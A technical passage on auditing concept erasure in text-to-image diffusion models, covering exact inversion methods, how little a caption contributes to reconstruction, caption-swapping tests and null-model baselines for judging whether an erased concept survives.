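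With 100 steps, the method keeps 101 arrays of 16,384 numbers, or about 1.65 million numbers. For editing, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues skip the 36 noisiest steps, which leaves just over a million. The stored maps also make it harder to check whether the recovered latent looks like ordinary noise. When no steps are skipped, the starting array does look ordinary, because it is the picture mixed with a large amount of fresh noise. An auditor who examined only that array would miss the maps, which have higher variance than ordinary noise and are negatively correlated from one step to the next.

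### Two coupled latents

*EDICT* makes inversion exact with far less storage. It carries two arrays, z and y, through sampling and uses each to update the other:

z_(t−1) = a_t · z_t + b_t · ε_θ(y_t, t)

y_(t−1) = a_t · y_t + b_t · ε_θ(z_(t−1), t)

To reverse a step, one first recovers y_t using a prediction at z_(t−1), which is already known. One can then use y_t to recover z_t in the same way. The calculation never needs a prediction at an unknown point, so it works for any denoiser, smooth or not. Glow's layers are reversible for a similar reason.

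The two arrays drift apart during sampling, so EDICT averages them after each step, with a weight of 0.93 on the array itself and 0.07 on the other. Inversion has to undo this averaging, which widens any gap between the arrays. Ignoring the denoiser's effect, the gap grows about 1,400-fold over 50 steps. EDICT uses double-precision arithmetic so that rounding errors stay small despite this growth.

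On 5,000 MS-COCO photographs, the autoencoder alone had a mean squared error of 0.015260, with pixel values from −1 to 1. EDICT had exactly the same error with 50, 200 and 1,000 steps, with and without a caption. Plain DDIM inversion without a caption had an error of 0.030 with 50 steps and 0.019 with 1,000. EDICT's result follows from its algebra, so it is not evidence of what the denoiser has learned.

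EDICT has to keep both arrays, 32,768 numbers in all, because they are no longer identical after inversion. When EDICT generates a new picture, both arrays start from the same random draw, so they are always identical at the start. An auditor could test how much the reconstruction depends on the difference between the inverted arrays by replacing y with a copy of z and sampling again.

EDICT also runs the denoiser twice as often as DDIM. *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) avoids the extra runs by computing each array from the two before it, but it too must keep a second array. EDICT can reverse its own steps exactly without following the probability-flow ODE closely. *Rex* (2025) cites a proof that EDICT's error in each step shrinks only in proportion to the step size. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps, so the total error may not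 shrink at all.

### Numbers fitted and then discarded

A method can fit many numbers without storing them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction*, introduce Latent Bias Optimization, which fits an array d_t at each step. This array, the latent bias, is the change from z_(t−1) to z_t, and it has to satisfy

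d_t = (1 − a_t) · z_t − b_t · ε_θ(z_t, t), where z_t = z_(t−1) + d_t

This is the exact DDIM inversion formula rearranged, and either gradient descent or fixed-point iteration can solve it. The method fits 819,200 numbers over 50 steps, but it no longer needs d_t once it has found z_t. Ordinary DDIM sampling from the final noise latent regenerates the picture, so the method stores nothing extra. An auditor should count only the picture-dependent numbers that reach the sampler, not every number the optimiser adjusted.

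The same number of latent values can contain more or less of the picture. Chen and colleagues also adjusted the autoencoder latent to bring the decoder's output closer to the photograph. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the PSNR to 28.1 dB, above the 26.75 dB from the encoder's own latent, although the noise latent still had 16,384 numbers.

Chen and colleagues compared many methods on the same 5,000 MS-COCO photographs, using 50 steps. The table gives each method's PSNR in decibels for two models and its storage for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two methods, TIC and RIVAL, save the network's internal features during inversion and reuse them during sampling.

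| Method | Extra numbers stored | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | none | 26.75 | 32.28 |
| Plain DDIM inversion | none | 14.10 | 16.04 |
| Negative-prompt inversion | none | 24.00 | 25.93 |
| Null-text inversion | 2,956,800 | 25.81 | 26.61 |
| EDICT | 16,384 | 26.18 | 31.84 |
| TIC | about 760 million | 26.69 | 31.47 |
| RIVAL | over 1 billion | 21.68 | 20.04 |
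| Latent Bias Optimization | none | 26.65 | 31.48 |

TIC stores roughly a thousand numbers for every colour value in the picture. It scores close to the autoencoder, but so does Latent Bias Optimization, which stores nothing extra. RIVAL stores even more than TIC and does worse than negative-prompt inversion. A method can also store information without any fitting. *Direct Inversion* (Elarabawy, Kamath and Denton, 2022) mixes the noise recovered by inversion back in during sampling.

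Rusanovsky and colleagues used ReNoise for their erasure audit. Chen and colleagues count 16,384 extra numbers for ReNoise, and even if all of them reached the sampler, null-text inversion adds far more, with millions. The extra parameters are not the audit's main weakness, because the noise latent is large enough to store the image without them.

### How much of the picture the extra numbers carry

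The amount of storage only limits how much of the picture the extra numbers could carry. They may carry far less, and null-text inversion is a good example. With the fitted encoding ∅_t, the guided prediction is

ε̃ = w · ε_θ(z_t, t, c) + (1 − w) · ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅_t)

Here w = 1 means no extra guidance, and Mokady and colleagues use 7.5. The recorded path came from inversion without extra guidance, so the fit works best when ε̃ equals the plain prediction ε_θ(z_t, t, c). That happens if ∅_t is the caption's encoding c, because the two terms then add up to that prediction.

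*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) draws this conclusion and replaces all the fitted encodings with the caption's encoding. The published version, *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025), reports visually equivalent reconstructions at more than 30 times the speed, but Chen and colleagues measured a PSNR 1.8 dB lower than null-text inversion's for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If their average PSNRs are converted to squared errors, however, negative-prompt inversion still achieves about 96% of null-text inversion's improvement over plain DDIM inversion. The 2,956,800 fitted numbers therefore mostly cancel the guidance, which the caption's encoding can do without being fitted to the image.

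This also explains why a random caption did no harm. An encoding that cancels the guidance from the right caption can also cancel it from a wrong one, so the result doesn't show that the encodings had stored the photograph. The remaining 1.8 dB may come from information in the encodings that is specific to the photograph, since at each step they correct the drift left by the inversion.

Fewer fitted numbers can also be enough. Mokady and colleagues fitted a single encoding of the empty prompt, made up of 59,136 numbers, and used it at every denoising step. The reconstruction was still accurate, but the fitting took 7,500 optimisation steps, or about 30 minutes. When they fitted the caption's encoding instead, the reconstruction was about as good, and they observed that visual information often ended up in one or a few of the tokens, which a count of the fitted numbers would not show.

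A more direct test would be to reconstruct one photograph using encodings fitted to another. An auditor could invert two photographs, A and B, with the same neutral caption, then regenerate B from its own noise latent and A's encodings. If B is reconstructed as well as before, the encodings contain little that is specific to either photograph. If parts of A appear in the output, the encodings were storing A. The captions must match because the encodings partly cancel the caption's effect, so a mismatch would degrade the image even if the encodings stored nothing about A. Shuffling one photograph's encodings between denoising steps would show whether each step needs its own correction.

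An auditor can use compression to put an upper limit on the information that the sampler needs from the fitted encodings. The auditor subtracts the caption's encoding from each fitted encoding, rounds the differences more and more coarsely, and compresses each result with an ordinary file compressor. The size of the smallest file that still gives the original PSNR is the upper limit. If 5.9 megabytes shrank to a hypothetical 20 kilobytes, the fitted encodings would contribute at most 20 kilobytes. The noise latent must also be measured this way before one can say whether the model shortens the picture's description.

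To study editing, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues took pictures generated by a model, extracted noise maps with their method, and shifted all the maps sideways by up to 16 pixels. The pictures moved with the maps and lost little quality. When they instead shifted the maps from which the model had originally generated the pictures, the pictures' structure disappeared. Both sets of maps reproduce the pictures perfectly when unshifted, and both contain the same number of values. The extracted maps seem to hold a picture's layout fairly directly, whereas with the original maps the layout depends on how the denoiser responds to them.

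### One learned word

At the other extreme, textual inversion stores very little. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) fits one new word vector to three to five photographs of an object, such as a teapot or a skull-shaped mug, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses the ordinary training loss, which measures how well the denoiser predicts the noise added to the photographs. After 5,000 optimisation steps, the new word, written S*, works in sentences such as "a photograph of S* on the beach".

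The generated images show the object in new poses and places, and Gal and colleagues describe them as variations that may differ from the original. They were still closer to the original than images generated from human descriptions of up to 30 words, which missed details such as the teapot's colour pattern. Sampling starts from random noise, so the noise latent can't have supplied the object. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a word vector has 768 numbers, and the noise latent has about 21 times as many.

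A vector of 768 numbers may be enough to reproduce an object that the model did not already represent. Personal objects of this kind were probably not in the training data, although Gal and colleagues assume this rather than test it. The model could assemble the object from things it already represents, such as skulls, mugs and glazed pottery, with the vector specifying only the combination. At 16 bits per number, the vector can hold 12,288 bits, while choosing one item from a catalogue of a billion takes only about 30.

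Whether the fitted parameters are enough to reconstruct an image also depends on how much of the image the noise latent already determines. When Mokady and colleagues fitted a caption's whole encoding so that any random noise latent would produce one particular photograph, the reconstruction was poor. When they fitted the encoding around a single recorded path, whose noise latent already determined most of the picture, the reconstruction was nearly as good as the autoencoder's.

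For an erasure audit, this makes textual inversion better evidence than a reconstruction from a noise latent, though still not proof that the concept survived. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it often recovered the concept from the model erased with UCE but hardly ever from the one erased by gradient ascent, so a fitted word can't rebuild a concept in every model. To interpret the UCE result, an auditor would also have to run the search, with the same number of fitted values and optimisation steps, on comparable objects that the model has certainly never seen. The number of steps matters because Kowalczuk and colleagues found that a long enough search can reproduce arbitrary pictures.

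## How little the text prompt contributes

When Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted pictures through erased models, they used each picture's caption as the prompt. A wrong or empty caption can often work as well, because a caption can hold only a tiny part of the information in a picture, and without guidance its effects on inversion and on sampling largely cancel. Reconstructing a church under the prompt "a church" is therefore weak evidence that the model still connects the word with the picture.

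### How many bits a prompt can hold

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 splits a prompt into tokens from a vocabulary of 49,408. It takes 77 tokens at a time, and two of them mark the start and the end, which leaves 75 for the text. The longest possible prompt therefore holds at most

75 × log₂ 49,408 ≈ 1,170 bits

A noise latent of 16,384 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes 262,144 bits, about 224 times as many as a full 75-token prompt can hold. The two-token prompt "a church" holds at most about 31 bits.

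These figures are upper limits, and nobody has measured how much information either input supplies. A real caption holds much less than its limit because people write sentences rather than random strings of tokens. The latent also holds less than its storage suggests, because many 16-bit values differ too little to change the picture. If, for illustration, we could round every number in the latent to the nearest 0.1 without visible damage, standard Gaussian noise would take about 5.4 bits per number, or 88,000 bits in all, which is still 75 times the prompt's maximum.

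A short prompt can nevertheless have a large effect, as when captions retrieved whole memorised photographs in Kowalczuk and colleagues' tests. So the bit counts show that a typed caption can't carry the picture itself, but not how much it matters in inversion. (Fitted prompt encodings are not typed text, and this limit doesn't apply to them.)

### Why the caption cancels

Suppose an auditor takes one step of plain DDIM inversion and then one step of sampling, with the same prompt c and no guidance. The result is

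z_(t−1) + b_t · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_(t−1), t, c)]

The second term is the error, which depends on how much the predicted noise differs between two nearby points under the same prompt. *FreeInv* (2025) and *Tuning-Free Inversion-Enhanced Control for Consistent Image Editing* (2023) both trace the reconstruction error to this difference.

To isolate the caption's part, let Δ(z, c) be the change that the caption makes to the prediction for an empty prompt:

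Δ(z, c) = ε_θ(z, t, c) − ε_θ(z, t, ∅)

The caption then contributes b_t · [Δ(z_t, c) − Δ(z_(t−1), c)] to the error. If the caption changes both noise predictions by the same amount, this term is zero, even if the change is large and the caption is wrong. In the earlier one-number example, b_t was about −0.158. If the caption "a parachute" adds 0.3 to the predicted noise at both points, inversion adds about 0.045 to the value and sampling removes it.

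Reconstruction works only if the auditor uses the same caption for inversion and sampling. If the auditor inverts under "a church" and samples under "a parachute", the error includes the full difference between the two captions' effects. Smaller steps don't remove this difference, because the two runs follow different differential equations. Image editors rely on it to change a photograph.

### Reconstructions with right, empty and random captions

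The table compares tests with Stable Diffusion. The first four rows use plain DDIM inversion without guidance, and the last two use null-text inversion.

| Test | Prompt | Guidance in sampling | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | empty | none | 21.4 |
| *Negative-prompt Inversion* | right caption | cancelled | 23.4 |
| Dong and colleagues | empty in inversion | strong | 13.6 |
| *Negative-prompt Inversion* | right caption | strong | 14.1 |
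| *Negative-prompt Inversion* | right caption, fitted empty prompt | strong | 26.1 |
| Mokady and colleagues | random caption, fitted empty prompt | strong | close to the autoencoder |

Without guidance, reconstructions score 2 dB higher with the right caption than with an empty prompt. The two scores come from different papers, so the caption may not be the cause of the gap. Turning on guidance has a much larger effect, lowering the score by 8 to 9 dB in each paper. With *EDICT*, the caption made no difference.

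A random caption usually describes something that isn't in the photograph, so Mokady and colleagues' test is close to a test with a contradictory caption. However, it used fitted encodings, which make it weaker evidence about plain inversion. Mokady and colleagues also inverted one photograph of a woman under three captions, which mentioned a forest, a drawing on her shirt and her blue hair. Inversion worked with all three, but editing the drawing required a caption that mentioned it.

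*FEC* (2023), a paper on image editing, suggests that the caption can matter. It reports that errors build up until reconstruction fails, especially with an inappropriate prompt or with guidance. This is compatible with the algebra, because the caption's effect cancels only if it is nearly the same at neighbouring points. The effect of a badly chosen caption might vary more between those points than that of a good one.

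The same reasoning applies to newer flow models such as FLUX, whose sampler also steps in a predicted direction that depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used an empty prompt in their failed attempts with Stable Diffusion 3.5, so we can't tell whether a caption would have helped. Testing this would require inverting the same photographs with correct, empty and contradictory captions, without guidance or fitted encodings.

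### How guidance amplifies the error

With w = 1 again meaning no extra guidance, the guided prediction is ε_θ(z, t, ∅) + w · Δ(z, c). If the auditor uses the same guidance in both directions, the caption's contribution to the error becomes

w · b_t · [Δ(z_t, c) − Δ(z_(t−1), c)]

At the common guidance scale of w = 7.5, a small mismatch becomes 7.5 times as large, and the next step starts from the wrong point. Guidance can also make the denoiser much steeper. If the predictions with and without the caption each have a Lipschitz constant of L, the guided prediction can have one as high as (2w − 1) · L, or 14L at this setting. In the earlier example, fixed-point iteration was guaranteed to converge for any L below about 6.7. With guidance, this bound guarantees convergence only for L below about 0.48.

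Editors often invert without guidance and then sample with it. This adds an error of b_t · (w − 1) · Δ(z_t, c) at each step, the full extra push towards the caption rather than a small difference between two pushes. Negative-prompt inversion removes this push. On the 100 MS-COCO photographs in *Negative-prompt Inversion*, the resulting gain in PSNR corresponds to a more than eightfold reduction in squared error.

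Mokady and colleagues found that reconstructions got worse as they raised the guidance strength during inversion from 1 to 8. Staniszewski and colleagues tested strengths from 1 to 5 for both inversion and generation, and suggest that the amplified error makes the latents useless for reconstruction. *CFG++* (2024) reports that DDIM inversion failed with ordinary guidance, but that a modified form reconstructed the source picture at every strength tested.

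The most detailed evidence comes from *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) by Zeng, who also led the earlier experiments on faces, bedrooms and churches, Hosoya and colleagues. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 700 prompts, using the same ten noise latents for each prompt. They inverted all 7,000 pictures by fixed-point iteration with the original prompt, 50 steps and guidance of 7 in both directions. To exclude the autoencoder's error, they started each inversion from the autoencoder latent that the model had produced, and compared the reconstruction with the picture decoded from that latent.

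The PSNR ranged from 6 dB, which is a complete failure, to nearly 70 dB, with an average of 40.6 dB. Some prompts worked with almost every latent, some with almost none, and for others the result depended on the combination. Differences between prompts accounted for 38.9% of the variance, and differences between latents for only 0.56%. The rest included the effects of particular combinations.

Zeng and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt steers sampling by summing w · |b_t| · ‖Δ(z_t, c)‖ over all the steps, a total they called "prompt pressure". Across the 700 prompts, its correlation with PSNR was −0.69, so images whose prompts steered sampling more strongly tended to reconstruct worse. But prompt pressure doesn't explain every failure. For the prompt "a plant against a wall", two latents with almost the same pressure reconstructed at 8.6 dB and 64.5 dB.

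The subject also made a large difference. In a second experiment, which combined 14 subjects with ten settings, pictures of dogs averaged 47.7 dB and pictures of squirrels only 15.0 dB. The same model had generated all of them from the same prompts, so a missing concept is an unlikely explanation for the low squirrel score, though an auditor who saw only the scores might conclude that someone had erased the concept from the model.

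Strong guidance could even reverse the usual interpretation of the reconstruction score. A model that firmly connects a word with a kind of picture may respond strongly to that word. This gives the prompt more influence over the image and tends to make reconstruction harder, so erasing the connection could improve the score.

Reconstruction improves when inversion and sampling use the same guidance strength, provided the solver can handle that strength. Zeng and colleagues compared the reconstructed latents with the generated ones using the negative logarithm of the mean squared error, where higher is better. The score was 1.82 with no guidance in inversion and a strength of 7 in sampling, and 9.83 with a strength of 7 in both. If the logarithm is natural, the squared error fell about 3,000-fold. Lowering the guidance only at steps where the solver failed to converge, and using the same reduced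 values in sampling, raised the score to 12.21.

### Erased concepts under their own names

The best reason to think the prompt can matter comes from erased models. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *TINA+* that standard DDIM inversion of an erased model fails when the prompt names the erased concept, which they attribute to the model counteracting the prompt. With an empty prompt, the result is closer to the original but still loses the concept, even on the model before erasure. They conclude that a meaningful prompt helps keep standard inversion accurate.

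If that is right, a reconstruction under the caption "a church" depends partly on how the model responds to the word. But Rusanovsky and colleagues also used captions, and their inversions succeeded on erased models. They used ReNoise instead of standard inversion, so the failure probably depends on the inversion method as well as the erasure.

Guidance may also have made the reconstruction worse. Xiang and colleagues used a guidance strength of 7.5 in their main experiments, where it had no effect because the prompt was empty. If they used the same strength when the prompt named the concept, guidance alone could have spoiled the reconstruction.

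Even without guidance, such a failure wouldn't show that the model had lost the concept. Under the simplest erasure formula, the prompt "a church" should have roughly the same effect as "a photo", and the effect of a neutral prompt cancels as well as that of any other. Another erasure method might make the model's response to "a church" vary sharply between neighbouring points, which would increase the solver's error even if the model could still draw churches from a different prompt.

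### Swapping the captions

An auditor can test the connection between text and image by changing only the caption. For each picture, the auditor inverts and samples without guidance under the right caption, then repeats the process with the same solver and number of steps under a wrong caption of similar length and wording. Each run uses the same caption for inversion and sampling, and the auditor compares each result with the autoencoder's own reconstruction.

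One set of pictures isn't enough, because some captions make inversion less accurate whatever the picture shows. Suppose an auditor uses pictures of churches and parachutes and gets these PSNRs.

| Pictures | Caption "a photo of a church" | Caption "a photo of a parachute" |
|---|---|---|
| Churches | 28.0 dB | 28.5 dB |
| Parachutes | 29.0 dB | 31.0 dB |

The church pictures alone suggest that the right caption is slightly harmful. But the word "church" costs parachute pictures 2 dB and church pictures only 0.5 dB, so it suits churches better. The auditor can calculate this advantage as

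(28.0 − 28.5) − (29.0 − 31.0) = 1.5 dB

This subtraction removes any fixed difference in difficulty between the two captions or between the two sets of pictures. A denoiser that ignored its prompt would score exactly zero, however closely it reconstructed the pictures, so a consistent advantage over many pictures is evidence that the model's response to the text depends on what the picture shows. The average PSNR of about 29 dB is not evidence of this, because a model with no connection between text and images could also reach it.

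Zeng and colleagues paraphrased a prompt about a cat on a wooden table in ten ways. The meaning barely changed, but the average PSNR ranged from 30.3 to 54.3 dB under strong guidance. An auditor should therefore average over several wordings of each caption. Including a wrong caption for something that looks similar, such as "a photo of a castle", would also help. If "church" beats "parachute" but not "castle", the model may be connecting "church" only with stone buildings.

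A score of zero is harder to interpret. A more accurate solver reconstructs the picture more closely under every caption, so the score shrinks even if the model strongly connects the text and the picture. With *EDICT*, the score would always be zero apart from rounding. The test therefore needs either a solver inaccurate enough for differences to show or a measure that doesn't depend on solver error, such as the likelihood of the picture under each caption.

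An erasure audit should run the test on the original model too. If the advantage is 1.5 dB before erasure and close to zero afterwards, the erasure has probably weakened the connection between the word and the picture. The model may still be able to draw churches without that word, just as the model erased with UCE could often draw its erased concept from a fitted word.

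## Untrained models and models never taught the concept as baselines

Comparing an erased model with the original shows what the erasure changed, but not what score to expect from a model that never had the concept (a null model). Without that baseline, even a score of 95% is hard to interpret. An auditor can get the baseline by putting a null model through exactly the same procedure. If the null model also scores 95%, the erased model's score is no evidence that it kept the concept.

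### Earlier uses of null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people felt. The standard analysis at the time didn't correct for the number of places tested in the brain, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks, where several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

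Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly determined a classifier's answer. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and checked whether the maps changed. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same, so they can't have depended on what the classifier had learned. An edge detector, which needs no training, produced maps that looked much like them. (The equivalent for inversion is the denoiser that always outputs zero.)

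The second test used the same kind of network, trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of the labels. On new pictures it did no better than guessing. The network had learned from real pictures, but it hadn't learned the relationship between pictures and labels that the maps were meant to explain. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed both tests.

Probing a network's activity raises a similar question, because the probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each English word a random part of speech from a list of 45 and trained probes on both the real and the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer predicted the real labels with 97.3% accuracy and the random ones with 92.8%. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes did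 almost equally well on the real labels, but the gap between real and random labels was 4.5 points for the first and 26 for the linear probe.

Subtracting a control can reverse the ranking of two layers. In the language model that Hewitt and Liang studied, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but its lead over the control was 5.4 points larger on the second. They also point out that if a representation loses no information, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Similarly, an accurate solver can recover a picture from its noise latent.

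Null models also have critics. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weight test depend on the pictures, and that guided backpropagation passes the test on specially designed tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that it relied on the language model more than its rivals did, so the paper questions the assumption that a control score comes entirely from the probe. An auditor should therefore run the null model on the same pictures as the audit and check what the null model contains.

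### Recognisable faces from an untrained denoiser

Xiang and colleagues ran this kind of control for inversion. They gave the denoiser random weights and used plain DDIM inversion, with an empty prompt, on 50 pictures of Taylor Swift and 50 in the style of Van Gogh. They then ran classifiers on the reconstructions. A Swift reconstruction counted as a success if a celebrity detector found a face and ranked her first among the people it could identify. The style classifier chose from 129 classes, so random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

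The classifiers recognised Swift in 86% of the reconstructions and Van Gogh's style in 48%, though the denoiser's training data contained no faces or paintings.

These figures limit how much an auditor can learn from a successful reconstruction. If a model with the concept always succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.86, or about 1.16, for Swift and 1/0.48, or about 2.1, for Van Gogh. An auditor who began at even odds would then put the probability that the model has the concept at 54% for Swift and 68% for Van Gogh. If a model with the concept succeeds only 90% of the time, the ratios fall to about 1.05 and 1.9.

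With only fifty pictures per concept, the usual 95% confidence intervals run from about 74% to 93% for Swift and from 35% to 61% for Van Gogh, so the highest possible ratios could be nearer 1.4 and 2.9. The rates also depend on the solver. When Xiang and colleagues made the inversion more accurate, the untrained denoiser's rates rose to 88% and 60%. The theory predicts this rise because most of the untrained denoiser's failures should come from numerical error.

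The autoencoder had still been trained, and its decoder was particularly well suited to the test pictures because Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated them. The 86% is therefore the false-positive rate of an untrained denoiser attached to a trained autoencoder. A system with no training would probably do much worse at reconstruction.

If an untrained denoiser's true rate of recognisable reconstruction is 86%, it has only about a 0.05% chance of succeeding on all 50 pictures, so a perfect score would be strong evidence that a model isn't untrained. But the auditor already knows this about the erased model, so testing more pictures doesn't solve the problem.

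### Why an untrained network is easy to beat

To find out whether someone can read Finnish, it is more useful to compare them with readers who don't know Finnish than with a person who can't read at all. Someone who reads only English would also copy out a Finnish sentence better than a person who can't read, because they know the alphabet.

An untrained denoiser has not learned the concept "church", but it also has not learned about edges, shadows, skies or anything else in pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on about 600 million pictures, so any difference between a version with "church" erased and an untrained network could come from this general knowledge.

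Xiang and colleagues reduced both false-positive rates to zero out of 50 by constraining the overall size of the arrays during inversion. This constraint rules out untrained networks, but a denoiser trained on faces other than Swift's would probably satisfy it, since it has learned to predict noise of the right size.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random weights "a low bar" and suggests several alternatives, including networks with one block of layers reset and networks stopped partway through training. The table adds two that suit image generators. The shuffled-caption model adapts a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who trained networks on shuffled labels.

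| Null model | What it has learned | What a higher score than this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | nothing | the tested model has learned something |
| One block reset | whatever the other blocks hold | that block matters |
| Stopped early in training | coarse regularities | later training matters |
| Trained on shuffled captions | what pictures look like | words and pictures are connected |
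| Trained without the concept | everything else | the concept itself matters |

The decisive baseline for testing whether a model still has the concept "church" is a model that was never taught it. Xiang and colleagues don't report one. The dog model was never taught churches and reconstructed them about as closely as dogs, but it takes no prompt and learned from a small set of similar photographs. A version of a large text-to-image model that was never taught the concept would be a better match for the models that auditors test.

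### Building a model that never learned the concept

The most direct way to get a model that was never taught a concept is to remove the concept from the training data and train from scratch. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) did this for paintings. They trained a text-to-image model on photographs alone to test whether a model needs to have seen art before it can learn an artist's style from a few examples.

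Ren and colleagues started with a large collection of captioned photographs. One filter removed the 4.7% whose captions contained words related to art. Another used CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, to remove the 16.7% that matched art terms. About 9.1 million pictures remained. They then trained both the autoencoder and the denoiser from scratch, following the design of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also replaced the usual text encoder, which had been trained on both pictures and text, with one trained only on text.

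A manual check of 10,000 pictures left after filtering found that about 0.7% still contained some kind of art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, compared with 3.15% before filtering. None contained a painting, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.03%, or some 2,700 paintings in the whole collection. An auditor would want to search for paintings directly, because even a few copies of one famous painting could matter.

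Training took 11,432 hours on A100 GPUs, against 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. This is expensive for a control experiment, but a large laboratory could afford it. The resulting model also differs somewhat from Stable Diffusion. On a standard set of everyday photographs, its FID, a common measure of image quality where lower is better, was 23.6, against 12.5 for Stable Diffusion.

If Stable Diffusion reconstructed Van Gogh's paintings more closely than the photographs-only model, the cause could be its autoencoder, its text encoder or its much larger training set. The best design is a matched pair of models with the same architecture, initial weights, autoencoder and number of training pictures, with extra photographs replacing the paintings in one training set. Using small models would make this affordable, and an auditor could repeat the experiment with different random initial weights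 to see how much the scores vary by chance.

The auditor also has to decide what the concept includes. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's. The same question applies to the null model, since a model trained on Munch's swirling skies may need to learn very little to imitate Van Gogh's. An auditor filtering out churches must similarly decide whether to remove cathedrals, bell towers and street scenes with a steeple in the background.

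Invented objects avoid much of this difficulty. An auditor could design a few objects that don't exist, render them from many angles and train an existing model further on the renderings under made-up names. The original model can't have been trained on these objects, so it serves as the baseline. The auditor can then erase an object from the further-trained model to create a realistic test case with a fully known history. However, a concept added at the end of training might be easier to erase than one the model learned from the start.

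For a model that already exists, the easiest option is to use recent photographs of new subjects. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out in 2022, so its training data can't include a building completed in 2025 or a product launched this year. A photograph taken yesterday of an ordinary village church wouldn't work, because the training data included plenty of other churches.

Ren and colleagues did find a difference between models trained with and without art when they tested StyleAligned, a method that transfers the style of a reference picture to new images without further training. On a measure of similarity to the artist's work, it scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the photographs-only model. The two models differ in other ways too, but a gap of this size suggests that style transfer depends much more than reconstruction on what the model has learned.

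After brief further training on 9 to 50 paintings by one artist, the model trained only on photographs imitated that artist about as well as Stable Diffusion did with the same kind of training. So if an erased style returns after training on a few examples, an auditor can't conclude that the style was still in the model before that training.

### Applying the baselines to concept erasure

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two standard measures, neither of which requires a model that never had the erased concept. Erasure effectiveness is the share of generated images in which a classifier still finds the concept, and model fidelity is how well the model still generates everything else.

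Researchers have reported that inversion can recover erased concepts from many models, but the strength of this evidence depends on the baseline. Suppose a classifier recognises churches in 96% of 200 reconstructions from the original model, 93% from the erased model and 60% from an untrained one (the numbers are invented). The erased model seems to have kept nearly everything. But if a model never taught the concept scores 92%, the erased model leads it by only one point, or two pictures. If the never-taught model scores 40% instead, the erased model's 93% gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 per picture and is evidence worth taking seriously.

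Other probes of erased models need the same comparison. Lu and colleagues tested several on ten kinds of object and three painting styles. Some probes used a search to find a text input that would bring the concept back, some supplied part of a picture, and one added extra noise during sampling. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. RECE, one of the erasure methods, repeatedly edits the model to block text encodings that still bring back the concept. Task Vector, another erasure method, trains a copy of the model on the concept, then shifts the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

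| Probe | UCE | RECE | Task Vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Fitted word | 71.2 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial prompt | 26.8 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Filling a hole in a picture | 69.1 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| Finishing the original model's image | 62.1 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Extra noise | 21.9 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

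The ranking of the erasure methods depends on the probe. With an adversarial prompt, RECE looks almost as thorough as gradient ascent, but a fitted word brings the concept back in 58.2% of RECE's images and 0.6% of gradient ascent's. STEREO does best against adversarial prompts and extra noise, but it is far worse than Task Vector at keeping the concept out of an image that the original model started. Task Vector's score rises from 6.2% with a fitted word to 66.8% when the model fills in a missing part of an image.

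Some of these disagreements may reflect what the model has kept, and others how much help each probe gives. All five methods score between 61.7% and 69.1% on filling holes, but their scores differ enormously when the probe uses a fitted word. The rest of the picture probably inflated gradient ascent's score on filling holes, and it would have raised the others too. Lu and colleagues argue that a model with no knowledge of a concept shouldn't be able to fill the hole correctly. This could be tested on a model that was never taught the concept. Such a model might do quite well on a church with a missing piece of wall, just by adding more wall.

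The extra-noise probe has a different bias. Lu and colleagues ran it several times and kept the image that best matched the concept's name. Picking the best of several attempts raises any model's score, so a null model should get the same number of attempts.

The baseline could also reveal when erasure has removed too much. Gradient ascent scores low on most of these probes, but this may partly reflect general damage, since the classifier recognised only 52.2% of its images of unrelated concepts, against 75.0% for UCE. A model trained normally without churches would not have this damage, so an erased model that scored well below it would probably have lost more than the concept.

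### Concept-specific activity inside erased models

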